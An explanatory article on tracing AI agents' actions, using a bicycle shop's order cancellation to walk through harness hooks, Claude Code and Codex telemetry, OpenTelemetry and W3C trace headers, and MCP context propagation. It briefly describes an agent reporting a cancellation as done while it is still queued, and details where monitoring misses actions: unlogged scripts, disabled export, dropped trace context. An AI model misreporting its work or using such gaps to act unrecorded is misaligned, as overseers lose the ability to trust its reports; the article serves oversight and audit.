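# System-level tracing of AI agent actions and its reach into third-party systems

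## Where can an AI agent's actions be recorded?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents write and run software, search the web, buy things, send email and edit databases, and much of this happens on computers that don't belong to the person who assigned the task. System-level tracing collects records of an agent's actions from the operating system, the network and the receiving services, as well as from the agent's own software. Operators use these records to find out why a task failed, and investigators use them after an accident to determine what the agent accessed or changed.

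### The agent loop and the parties to it

A language model only outputs text, so any change in the world comes from another program that acts on that text. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as three components: the model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that handles prompts, tool calls and the state of the task. Engineers call the tool framework and the control loop together the harness.

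In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model's answer may contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives its inputs. If it does, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop stops when the model answers without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

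A tool can be as small as a calculator or as broad as a shell that runs any command on the machine. Often it is a thin wrapper around an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. OpenTelemetry is an open project whose software and naming rules let programs emit records in a common form. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction on the user's behalf as examples of what a model can do through API calls.

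For example, a bicycle shop orders the same box of brake cables twice, and the owner tells an AI purchasing agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent sends a cancel request to the supplier's API and gets the reply "202 Accepted". Inside the supplier's system, the request changes the order's status and triggers a refund, an automatic email and a change to the stock count.

The shop is the principal, the party the agent acts for. The agent operator runs the harness, and may be a software company that rents out purchasing agents or the shop itself. The model provider runs the model, usually on its own servers, so every turn of the loop is already a request over the network. The supplier is the third party, because neither the shop nor the operator runs its systems.

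By default, each of these parties has records only of what passes through its own machines. The model provider can keep the conversation, including the tool calls and any results the harness sends back, but the exchange between the harness and the supplier does not go through the provider's servers. OpenTelemetry cautions that the provider's name in the operator's records is based on the information available to the recording software. It may differ from the actual provider, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them to other companies' models.

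### From the model's output to the supplier's database

The journey begins with a line of text from the model, something like:

`cancel_order(order_id="B-1042", reason="duplicate")`

The harness checks that a tool of that name exists, perhaps asks a person for approval, looks up the shop's key to its supplier account, and builds the request. The harness is the first recording point, and its log can show which tool the model called, the inputs, and the result.

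The harness runs as a process, a running program with its own share of the computer's memory. Its request contains the shop's key, which must not be sent unencrypted, so a library inside the process encrypts the request with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most traffic between programs and web services. According to Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, TLS is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. The client can verify which server it has reached, only the two ends of the connection can read the data, and the recipient can detect any change made in transit. These properties should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network.

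TLS leaves the server's network address visible and, Rescorla notes, also the length of the data, unless one of the ends pads it. TLS requires the server to prove its identity but makes this optional for the client, so a supplier can often identify its caller only by the key inside the request. That key identifies the shop's account, but it may not show whether a person or an agent was using the account.

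The process has to send the encrypted bytes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network card. It does this by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Opening a file, starting another program and connecting to a remote address also require system calls. The kernel is the second recording point. A record made there can show which process contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent, but not the text of the cancel request, which is already encrypted. An observer with sufficient rights on the machine can still read the text inside the process just before the library encrypts it, which is how Zheng and colleagues capture an agent's exchanges with its model.

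Even when the harness logs every tool call, a kernel record adds useful information if the tool is a shell. Suppose the model has no `cancel_order` tool, so it writes a short script that contacts the supplier and asks the harness to run it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor inside the application would record a successful "execute script" call but not what the script then did. A system-level monitor can record that a process wrote to a file, but not why.

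From the network card, the request may go straight to the supplier or pass through a proxy, a program that forwards requests and returns the replies. A company that runs agents can require all their traffic to pass through its own proxy, usually called a gateway. The gateway is the third recording point. It can record every request and reply that passes through it in full if it has the keys to decrypt them. Without the keys, it can record only the destination, the time and the amount of data.

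Which of these applies depends on where the encryption ends. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines web requests and replies, describes how a confidential TLS connection can tunnel through a shared firewall proxy, which passes along bytes it cannot read. To read them, the gateway has to be an end of the connection, so the harness opens one encrypted connection to the gateway and the gateway opens another to the supplier. The operator must set this up on the agent's machine, because TLS is designed to keep out attackers on the path, and an intermediary the client has not chosen is indistinguishable from such an attacker at the protocol level (Fielding, 2022).

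The supplier's server decrypts the request, checks the shop's key, puts the cancellation in a queue and replies "202 Accepted". Perhaps seconds or hours later, another of the supplier's programs takes the job from the queue. It changes the status of order B-1042 in the database, starts a refund through a payment company, passes a message to the mail system and adds one box of cables to the stock count. The supplier's service is the fourth recording point. Its audit log (a record of who did what in the service) can show both the request and the changes that followed inside the service.

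Meanwhile, the reply has travelled back through the gateway and the kernel to the harness, which adds it to the conversation. The model may well then tell the owner that it has cancelled the order, even though the job could still be in the queue.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Records at any of these points come in several forms. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* uses "telemetry" for all the data a system emits about its own behaviour, and distinguishes logs, metrics and traces.

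A log is a series of timestamped messages. One line might read "14:03:07 cancel_order B-1042 returned 202". That line may not be linked to the lines around it, which on a busy machine may belong to other tasks. For this reason, OpenTelemetry considers logs insufficient for tracing a program's execution unless something ties them to a particular request.

Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as cancel requests per hour or the share of those requests that failed. They suit an operator who watches thousands of agents and wants to know whether something has changed since yesterday. They don't show what happened to one box of brake cables. They can also look normal while the work goes wrong. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop whose site could be up all the time and still not reliably add the black shoes to the cart when the customer clicks the button.

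A trace follows a single request through all the programs that handle it. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation's name, start and end times, and further details called attributes. Spans are nested, so an operation appears beneath the one that caused it. When a customer loads a web page, the request may pass through an entry server, a back-end service and a database, and each step adds a span to the same trace. OpenTelemetry has drafted standard operation names for agents, including `invoke_agent` for a run of the agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. In the shop's case, the span for the whole run could contain one span for each call to the model and one for `cancel_order`. The `cancel_order` span could in turn contain a span for the outgoing web request, with the status code 202 among its attributes.

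The operator's trace normally stops at the supplier's system. A complete trace is fairly easy to assemble when one organisation runs every service and collects all the spans. A supplier may trace its own queue, database and mail system just as carefully, but it stores those spans itself, as part of its own trace.

### An action and its effect

The agent's action in this example is sending a cancel request. Its effects are the order's new status, the refund, the email and the new stock count. When an agent deletes a file on its own computer, the kernel receives the request, carries out the deletion and returns the outcome, so one record can cover both the action and its effect. Between the shop and the supplier, one company's system sends the request and the other's carries it out, so a record on one system may not cover both.

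The status code in an HTTP reply can show that the requested work is unfinished. Fielding labels all codes beginning with 2 "successful", but only some of them mean that the work is done. Code 200 means that the request has succeeded, and 201 that the server has created something new. Code 202 means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it. Fielding calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". It lets a server hand the work to another process, such as one that runs once a day, without keeping the client connected. That process may still reject the request, for instance because a parcel has already left the warehouse, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards. The standard recommends that the reply point to a status monitor, where the client can check on the request later.

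Shopify, a platform for online shops, has an API that works much like the supplier's. Shopify's *Cancel an order* documents a single call that refunds the customer, sends a notification, restocks the inventory and records the reason for the cancellation. The sample reply contains an empty list of errors and the identifier of a job marked `"done": false`. A log that stored this reply would show a request with no errors, but no proof that anything had happened yet. The caller has to check a separate record for the outcome, described in Shopify's *Order Cancel Job Result* (2026). This record shows whether the job is still queued or has run, the status of the cancellation and any errors. It links to the order but has no field of its own for the refund, the notification or the stock.

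Besides the problem of timing, a request may not mention everything that will follow from it. Shopify lets the caller choose whether to refund the payment, notify the customer and restock the goods, so a log of the request records those choices. But when an order is cancelled without a refund, the platform still voids authorised payments, which isn't stated in the sample request. The bicycle shop's supplier offers no such settings. Its API takes an order number and a reason, and the supplier's internal rules add the refund, the email and the stock change, so even a complete record of the agent's action would contain none of them.

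The shop may learn of some of these changes anyway. The refund should appear on a bank statement within days, and the owner may receive the email if the supplier's rules include them as a recipient. The shop has probably never had permission to read the database that holds the stock count. For anyone who lets an agent act through other people's services, it matters which of the resulting changes they can learn of, and from whose records.

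## What does an agent's own log of tool calls contain?

The harness handles both the model's request and the tool's result, so it can record a tool call without help from any other system. One way to record the call is with hooks (also called callbacks), which are code from the operator that the harness runs at fixed moments.

### Before and after a call

The *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, documents when these hooks run. When the model calls a tool, Claude Code first checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. If the check fails, neither the before-call hook nor the failure hook runs, so a log built from them has no entry for the attempt.

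If the check succeeds, Claude Code runs the `PreToolUse` hooks. Each one receives the session ID, the working directory, the tool's name, the arguments and an ID for the call. A hook can let the call continue, block it or rewrite its arguments. Claude Code then applies its allow and deny permission rules and asks the user if the rules require it. The tool runs only after this step. If it succeeds, the `PostToolUse` hooks receive the tool's name, arguments, result and running time. If it fails, the `PostToolUseFailure` hooks receive the error.

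A short script attached to these hooks can write a log. For the bicycle shop's cancellation, a harness that combined the request, the approval and the result might store an entry like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:07Z",
  "session": "s-7f31",
  "user": "owner@bikeshop.example",
  "call_id": "call-19",
  "tool": "cancel_order",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "B-1042", "reason": "duplicate"},
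  "decision": "accept",
  "decision_source": "user_temporary",
  "success": true,
  "duration_ms": 412,
  "result": "202 Accepted"
}
```

The call identifier links the request to its own approval and result when several calls run at once. The value `user_temporary` is Claude Code's term for a person clicking "Yes" for this one call. The duration covers only the tool's execution. In Claude Code's hooks, it excludes the time the owner spent deciding whether to approve the call, which could be much longer than 412 milliseconds.

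### What Claude Code and Cowork export

Some agents have built-in telemetry, so operators can get such records without writing hooks. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, collects this telemetry from Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. Cowork is an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that can read files, run code in a sandbox, search the web and work in services such as Slack and Jira. It reaches those services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to outside tools and data.

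Both products export these five types of event:

- `user_prompt`, when the user gives an instruction
- `api_request`, for each request to the model, with its cost and length
- `api_error`, when such a request fails
- `tool_decision`, when the user or a rule allows or refuses a tool call
- `tool_result`, when a tool finishes

Claude Code has many more event types. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation page for Claude Code's telemetry, lists over twenty, including logins, new connections to MCP servers and changes of permission mode. The identifier `prompt.id` links each instruction to the model requests and tool calls that followed from it.

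Claude Code exports nothing until someone turns telemetry on, and by default the telemetry omits most of the content. Suppose the shop's agent ran in Claude Code and reached the supplier through an MCP server that the owner had set up. With telemetry on and other settings at their defaults, the log would show that a tool named `mcp_tool` ran successfully, how long it took, how the call was approved, and that the arguments came to 42 bytes. It would not contain the words "cancel" or "B-1042", because Claude Code replaces the names of tools on user-configured servers with that placeholder and omits the arguments. It would record the length of the owner's instruction but not its text.

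Five settings add content to the export:

| Setting | What it adds | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of the user's instructions, and of the model's replies unless the next setting excludes them | None given |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of the model's replies | 60 KB by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Tool and server names, shell commands and other arguments | 512 characters per argument value and about 4,000 in total, but shell commands in full |
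| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | What went into each tool and what came out, in traces only | 60 KB per item by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Every request to the model and every reply, with the whole conversation | 60 KB by default, or none if Claude Code writes them to files |

With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` turned on, the shop's log would contain `cancel_order` and the order number, but not the reply "202 Accepted", because the `tool_result` event records only the result's size in bytes. To keep the reply, the shop would need either `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` or `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`. The first depends on traces, which Claude Code offers as a beta feature, and the second stores everything anyone has typed into the conversation. Anthropic warns that arguments, too, may contain sensitive values, and leaves it to the operator to filter them.

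Cowork has fewer settings. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page, it exports only metadata by default, and the `otlpContentCapture` setting adds prompts and tool details. Niemi describes Cowork as including full details automatically, which doesn't match the current documentation. A company that set up its monitoring from that older description should check what it is receiving.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produces a similar log. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a session-start event that records the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected MCP servers. From this event, an investigator can see what the agent was allowed to do when the session began. The user's text is again absent by default. Codex's result event includes an excerpt of the output, while Claude Code's gives only its size. If the shop used Codex, "202 Accepted" would probably fit in the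 excerpt.

### Who started the call and who approved it

Anthropic attributes every command, file edit and MCP call in Claude Code's logs to the person who started the session, rather than to a separate account for the agent. The logs identify that person by email address if they signed in with a Claude account. If Claude Code uses an API key or reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the only identifiers in the events are a session number and a random identifier for the installation, and the operator has to add the person's name.

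The source in the approval field can be the user, a hook or `config`. Claude Code uses `config` for project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags, the current permission mode and tools that it treats as safe in themselves, and the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. If the owner approves the first cancellation in an interactive session with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code logs that click as `user_permanent` and every later cancellation under the same rule as `config`. By spring the log might contain fifty accepted cancellations, even though the owner personally approved only the first.

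Codex's decision event likewise records a verdict (approved, denied or aborted) and its source. In both products, "approved" can mean that a rule allowed the call without anyone looking at it.

### One entry, many actions

A tool such as `cancel_order` does one thing, so one log entry describes a call to it fairly well. A shell command can do many things. If the agent writes a script called `tidy_orders.py` and runs it, the log may contain a single entry with the command `python3 tidy_orders.py`, a running time of nine seconds and a success flag. The script could have cancelled one order or forty, and it could also have downloaded and started another program.

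The script's text may be elsewhere in the log, since the agent had to write the file. But if the agent used Claude Code's file-writing tool, the script is logged as an argument to that tool, and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` cuts it off after 512 characters, perhaps a dozen lines. The fuller settings can preserve a longer script. Even then, a reader may not be able to tell which orders the script cancelled, because that depends on the data it read when it ran.

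The same problem affects file edits. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests using after-call hooks to log all file modifications to an audit trail. A hook that matches only the editing tools will miss changes made by shell commands, as Anthropic notes in the hooks documentation. Claude Code can partly fill this gap by listing the files that changed in a code repository while a shell command ran. The list leaves out ignored files and doesn't cover commands that run in the background. It may also miss a change or include one made by another program at the same time. Anthropic calls it "best effort" and advises operators to use it to find things to review, not to enforce a policy.

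A list of changed files wouldn't help the bicycle shop, because the script's important actions were requests to the supplier. Recording those requests requires a monitor outside the harness.

### What the tool returned

The result field contains whatever the tool returned to the harness. For `cancel_order`, that is the supplier's "202 Accepted". The log marks the call as a success even if the cancellation is still in the supplier's queue, because the tool ran and returned no error.

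A tool can also discard information before the harness logs its result. Suppose `cancel_order` returns "Order cancelled" for any status code beginning with 2. The harness would store that sentence, and neither the model nor a later investigator could tell from the log that the supplier had promised less. Logs of shell commands have a similar weakness. According to *Codex CLI Observability Dashboards* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex records a command's exit code (the number a program returns when it ends) and a truncated copy of its output. Zero conventionally means success, but a carelessly written script can return zero after half of its steps have failed.

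The log can also record a failure when the action succeeded. If the supplier cancels the order but the connection drops before the reply arrives, the tool reports a failure, and the agent may try again. A second cancellation is probably harmless, but a purchasing agent that retries an order after a lost reply could create a duplicate like the one the owner now wants to cancel.

An after-call hook can replace a tool's result before the model receives it. Anthropic says that by then any file writes, commands and network requests have already taken effect, and that the telemetry captures the original output. An investigator who wants to know why the agent took its next action therefore needs the replacement as well.

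### Why operators start with this log

Despite these gaps, most questions about an agent's behaviour are easiest to answer from the harness log. Niemi wants records of what an agent is doing "(and why)" for threat detection, incident response and compliance. If the supplier phones the shop about order B-1042, the owner can search the log for the order number, provided the shop has turned on the fuller settings. The `prompt.id` in the matching entry links it to the instruction "cancel the duplicate", the text the model wrote before the call, and the click that approved the call.

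No other record is likely to contain all of that. The model provider's copy of the conversation may lack the approval, because the owner answers the permission prompt inside the harness, and the supplier has no reason to know what the owner asked for. The model's stated reason is of limited use, though, because Claude Code always removes extended thinking from its exports, and the visible text that remains is only the model's own account of why it made the call.

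The log is also easy to obtain. A developer can turn it on in Claude Code with a few environment variables, without administrator rights or installing anything in the operating system. Claude Code emits the raw events without analyzing them, so the operator needs other software to detect that, say, an agent has cancelled fifty orders in an hour.

### The program that acts also writes the record

The whole log depends on the harness. The same is true for other agents built on Claude Code with Anthropic's software kit, because the Claude Code program produces all the telemetry and the kit adds none, according to Anthropic's guide to the kit. If that program misreports a call, the log has no independent record that would reveal the error.

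Ordinary bugs are enough to make an agent's log wrong or send it to the wrong place. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failures of the permission prompt as `user_reject`, the value for a person who chose "No", so a count of refusals from those records would have included some that no user had made. Until version 2.1.251, a developer's own setting could divert logs and traces from the company's chosen collector in one tracing mode. Anthropic has documented and fixed both faults, but an operator who looked only at the log would probably have missed them.

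Records can also be missing without any visible error. Cowork sends its events from inside a virtual machine, so they are silently lost if the company restricts that machine's network access without allowing the collector's address. Vaughan reports that in May 2026 Codex still had gaps in its telemetry when another program ran it as an MCP server. A developer using Claude Code can turn off event export unless an administrator has locked that setting.

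A logging hook can also fail, and by default the tool call goes ahead anyway. Anthropic's `onFailure: "block"` setting stops the action when the hook fails. If a company would rather lose an hour's work than have an unrecorded action, it makes sense to turn this setting on and log the request before the call. A hook that runs after the call can't prevent an unrecorded action, because by the time it fails, the cancel request has already reached the supplier.

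## How do tracing standards join the steps of an agent's work?

Claude Code's log uses its own identifiers to link a tool call to its approval and result. The supplier's software doesn't record those identifiers, so they don't help trace the request after it leaves the harness. Following a request from one program to another requires both to store the same identifier, and the first to send it in a form the second can read. Engineers call this distributed tracing and developed it for web services long before language models could call tools.

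### From Google's search engine to a common header

In the 2000s a single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services. An engineer who knew only that the search was slow couldn't tell which service was causing the delay. Sigelman and colleagues at Google described the company's solution in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010). Dapper assigned each traced request a number, passed the number along with every call that the request caused, and collected each program's record of its part. Most developers at Google didn't have to do anything to enable this, because the Dapper team put the tracing code in the few libraries that nearly all the company's programs used to call one another.

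Later systems kept Dapper's three identifiers:

- The trace ID is the same for every span that belongs to one request.
- The span ID identifies a single operation.
- The parent ID is the span ID of the operation that caused this one. The first span, called the root, has no parent.

A program can rebuild the tree from these values even if the spans arrive out of order from many machines whose clocks aren't synchronized, because each span's parent ID determines where it belongs.

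Other companies copied the design but used different headers (the labelled lines that accompany a web request). Twitter's Zipkin had one set and Uber's Jaeger another, so a request that crossed from one system to the other could lose its trace. The W3C, which publishes many of the web's technical standards, settled on a common format in 2020 with its Trace Context standard. The main header is `traceparent`:

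`traceparent: 00-7c1e04b9d2f84a6f93b05ed81a2c46e7-d45a1b7c9e306824-01`

| Part | Length in hexadecimal digits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | 2 | Version of the format |
| `7c1e04b9d2f84a6f93b05ed81a2c46e7` | 32 | Trace ID |
| `d45a1b7c9e306824` | 16 | Parent ID, which is the span ID of the sender's current operation |
| `01` | 2 | Flags (`01` means that the sender may have recorded the trace) |

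The receiver creates a span with a new ID, keeps the trace ID and stores the sender's span ID as the parent. If it then calls another service, it sends its own span ID in the third position.

The header contains no names or descriptions, so it reveals very little to an outside service. Two companion headers can hold more. `tracestate` is for data that tracing products need, and `baggage` is for any values the developers choose to pass along, such as a customer number. An operator should be careful with baggage, because a harness may send it to every outside service the agent contacts.

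### The bicycle shop's trace

Suppose the owner asks the agent to cancel the duplicate order at 14:03:00, and the harness and its web library both record spans. The trace could look like this, with the span IDs cut to four digits:

| Span | Span ID | Parent ID | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent purchasing` | `a10f` | none | 0.000 s | 8,960 ms |
| `chat` (the model asks for the cancellation) | `b24e` | `a10f` | 0.020 s | 2,290 ms |
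| `execute_tool cancel_order` | `c389` | `a10f` | 6.700 s | 412 ms |
| `POST` (the request to the supplier) | `d45a` | `c389` | 6.721 s | 373 ms |
| `chat` (the model reports to the owner) | `e56b` | `a10f` | 7.130 s | 1,810 ms |

All five spans have the trace ID `7c1e04b9…`. The harness sends the supplier the `traceparent` header shown earlier, with the ID of the `POST` span as the parent.

The agent waits from 2.310 to 6.700 seconds while the owner reads the permission prompt. Some products also record this wait. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for agents on its hosting platform, lists approvals among the spans nested under `invoke_agent`.

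The tree can also contain detail that the harness's log lacks. If the connection had dropped twice and the tool had retried each time, the log would still have one entry for `cancel_order`, but the trace would have three `POST` spans beneath that call.

### OpenTelemetry's names for an agent's steps

The W3C standard covers the identifiers but not the names of the operations. In 2023 and early 2024, several projects that traced language models each invented their own names, so a chart built for one project's data could come out empty with another's. OpenTelemetry set up a working group in 2024 to agree on a common set. These are its main operations for agents:

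| Operation | What the span covers | Typical attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | The agent's name, ID and version, and the model |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | The agent's name, the conversation ID, and the amount of text read and written |
| `invoke_workflow` | A run of a planned series of steps, which may involve several agents | The workflow's name |
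| `execute_tool` | One tool call | The tool's name and type, and the call ID |
| `chat` | One request to a model | The provider, the model requested and the model that answered |

OpenTelemetry makes few of the attributes compulsory. For `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`, it requires only the operation and the model provider in every case, and it requires the agent's name and the conversation ID only when the recording software has them. For `execute_tool`, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation in every case and recommends the tool's name. A span could therefore meet the strict requirements without showing which tool the agent used.

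Recording software should leave out the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the tool's arguments and result unless someone opts in, because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of space. OpenTelemetry suggests that operators with sensitive data or high volumes store this content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put only a reference to it on the span.

With these defaults, the shop's trace would contain `cancel_order` but not its arguments or the text of the supplier's reply. The `POST` span could still expose some of this information, because it normally records the web address and the status code. If the supplier's API puts the order number in the address, the trace includes the order number "B-1042" and the status code 202. An operator who wants to keep order numbers out of the trace has to filter that span as well.

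Software doesn't always follow the recommended default. Cloudflare documents two agent frameworks that produce the standard spans, Think and Flue. Think stores no messages or tool contents unless the developer asks for them, while Flue stores messages, instructions, arguments and results unless the developer turns this off.

OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists conventions specific to MCP, including attributes for the method, the protocol version, the session and the address of any resource that the client reads. For a tool call, the method is `tools/call`, and the tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`, the same attribute as for any other tool. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, warns developers against using `mcp.tool.name`, which the conventions don't define.

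### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The conventions have changed several times. In 2025, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the attribute that identified the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.39 added the MCP conventions and version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow`. Later OpenTelemetry text splits `invoke_agent` into two kinds of span, one for a call to an agent elsewhere and one for an agent running in the same program.

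OpenTelemetry then created a separate repository for the conventions in May 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates their move out of the main collection to June. The newer text has operations for planning and for an agent's memory.

The conventions probably didn't also become stable that month, although Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote on 22 June that the working group had stabilised them. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's own pages gave their status as "Development", which means that names and structure may still change. The notice that replaced those pages, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, gives the new location and doesn't mention stability. Wang found on 21 August that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Shah's article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although version 1.37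 had replaced it the year before. Shah may have mistaken the move for a release.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing recording software should keep using its current version of the conventions and switch to the newest only if the operator sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. The shop could easily run two libraries that use different versions. A search of old traces for `gen_ai.provider.name` would then find spans from one library and silently miss those from the other. The IDs would still match, because the W3C format doesn't depend on attribute names.

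### Through an MCP server or to a second agent

If the shop's agent reaches the supplier through an MCP server, two programs handle the call before the supplier does. The harness contains an MCP client, which sends a message to the server, and the server makes the web request. The client can put the trace context in the message's `_meta` field:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 19,
  "method": "tools/call",
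  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "B-1042", "reason": "duplicate"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e04b9d2f84a6f93b05ed81a2c46e7-f67c0a3e5d128b46-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The MCP server reads the field and creates a span with `f67c0a3e5d128b46` as its parent. It then sends the supplier an ordinary `traceparent` header with the same trace ID. The finished tree has two more levels than the one in the table, one for the client's call and one for the server's handling of it.

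The context is inside the message because an MCP server can run as a local program that exchanges text directly with the harness, without web headers. OpenObserve notes that the `_meta` field works for both local and remote servers. The Model Context Protocol project set out the key names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in its proposal SEP-414. StudioMeyer's *mcp-otel*, a package that adds tracing to MCP programs, links the proposal to the protocol's release candidate of 28 July 2026. SEP-414 describes the format for clients that send the context but doesn't require clients to send it.

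MCP software can support tracing without recording any spans. In March, Kludex (2026) proposed a change to MCP's Python library that creates client and server spans and adds the trace context to each request. The library discards these spans unless the developer has also set up OpenTelemetry's recording software. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, can add the context to outgoing calls, but its server-side code covers only MCP servers in the same process. An MCP server on another company's machine needs its own tracing.

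A second agent can join the trace in much the same way. Sentry's *AI agent observability* gives the example of a research agent that calls a tool named `transfer_to_writer`. The writing agent's whole run appears beneath that tool call, even though it uses another company's model. The tracing library can keep the context in memory if both agents run in one program, but if the second agent runs elsewhere, the caller has to send the context and the other operator has to accept it. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which code editors use to communicate with coding agents, would reserve the same three keys for this purpose.

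Even if the second agent returns no spans, the caller can record its own `invoke_agent` span. The shop would then know which agent it called, when, and how long the answer took, but not what the second agent did to produce it.

### Where the chain breaks

Every program along the way has to pass the context on. The script `tidy_orders.py` from the previous section probably won't. The harness starts it as a separate process, and unless someone has arranged otherwise, the script's web library doesn't receive the trace context. The script may then send forty cancel requests without the header that carries the context. The trace would contain one `execute_tool` span of nine seconds with nothing beneath it, as if the script had never contacted the supplier.

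The harness could pass the context to the script in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from the process that starts it. OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise this method in 2026. The script or its libraries would also have to read the variable and create spans. For tools that automatic recording doesn't cover, OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand, which is hard to do for a script that the agent wrote a few seconds earlier.

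Adding tracing to even an established framework takes a lot of work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find places in the framework where recording code can go, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code.

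Queues are another common place for a trace to break. If the supplier's server saves the trace context with the queued cancellation, the program that later processes it (the worker) can continue the trace. Otherwise the worker starts a new trace, and the refund and the stock change are recorded under a trace ID unconnected to the shop's request. A worker may also process two hundred cancellations in one batch. A span can have only one parent, so OpenTelemetry also lets it carry links, which are references to spans in other traces. A reader can follow the links back to each original request if the tracing software displays them.

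Scheduled jobs create a similar problem. Suppose the agent schedules another check of the order for nine the next morning. The scheduler starts that run with a new root span, and unless the harness saved the original trace context with the job, nothing in the trace connects the check to the cancellation.

An ordinary conversation can also produce several traces. On Cloudflare's platform, each request to the agent and its response form one trace, and all the traces in a conversation share a conversation ID. An investigator who wants to see everything the agent did for the owner has to search by conversation ID, because a trace ID returns only one exchange.

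Long runs can also leave gaps in a trace, because tracing software normally sends a span only after the operation has ended. If the harness crashes fifty minutes into an hour's work, the finished tool calls may already be in the store, but the `invoke_agent` span above them never arrives, so their parent ID matches nothing. A reader can at least see from this that something is missing, whereas the sender's tree looks complete when a program drops the header.

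### At the supplier's border

When the cancel request reaches the supplier, the supplier's server may continue the trace, ignore the header or restart the trace with a new ID. The W3C standard explicitly allows a restart, an option intended for servers at the entrance to a secure network. If outsiders could decide which requests the supplier records, they might flood its tracing system, so a cautious supplier has good reason to choose its own IDs and flags.

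Suppose this supplier continues the trace. Its web server creates a span whose parent is the shop's `POST` span. The worker adds spans for the order's new status, the refund, the email and the stock count, all under the trace ID `7c1e04b9…`. The shop receives none of these spans, because the supplier keeps them and the `traceparent` header has no field for where to send them. In the shop's copy, the trace still ends with the 373-millisecond request and its 202 response.

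The shared ID is still useful because the owner can read it to the supplier over the phone, and a support engineer can use it to find the cancellation. If the supplier restarted the trace, the engineer won't find it this way unless the supplier's server kept the shop's ID as a link. The W3C's working group has drafted a reply header, `traceresponse`, that would let a service return the new ID to the caller.

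To get the spans back automatically, the two companies would need an agreement. The supplier would have to accept the shop's trace ID or store a link to it, and carry the context through its queue so that the trace included the refund and the stock change. It would also have to record the shop's requests reliably, although many operators keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. In return, it might limit how many traces each customer could ask for.

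They would then have to decide how the shop gets the spans. The supplier could send them to an address that the shop provides, or let the shop look them up. A lookup should check the shop's account as well as the trace ID, which isn't a secret because every service that handles the request may have a copy.

The supplier probably wouldn't want to share its internal spans unchanged, since they can include its machine names, database queries and perhaps other customers' data. It would more likely share a short list of events, such as "order cancelled", "refund started" and "stock changed". OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents don't define these events, so the companies would have to agree on names and attributes. The attributes matter because a span for a database update may show only that the update took twelve milliseconds and returned no error. The shop would learn the order's new status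 only if the supplier added it as an attribute.

They would need a time limit too, because the refund may take days. The refund also involves a payment company that stores its own traces. The supplier can report that it asked for the refund, but getting the payment company's spans would require another agreement.

Some services already give customers traces of the work done on their side. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces from the company's Managed Agents, model API and software kits. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that customers can send these traces to the monitoring tools they already use. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reported in November that Databricks's MLflow had become a supported destination.

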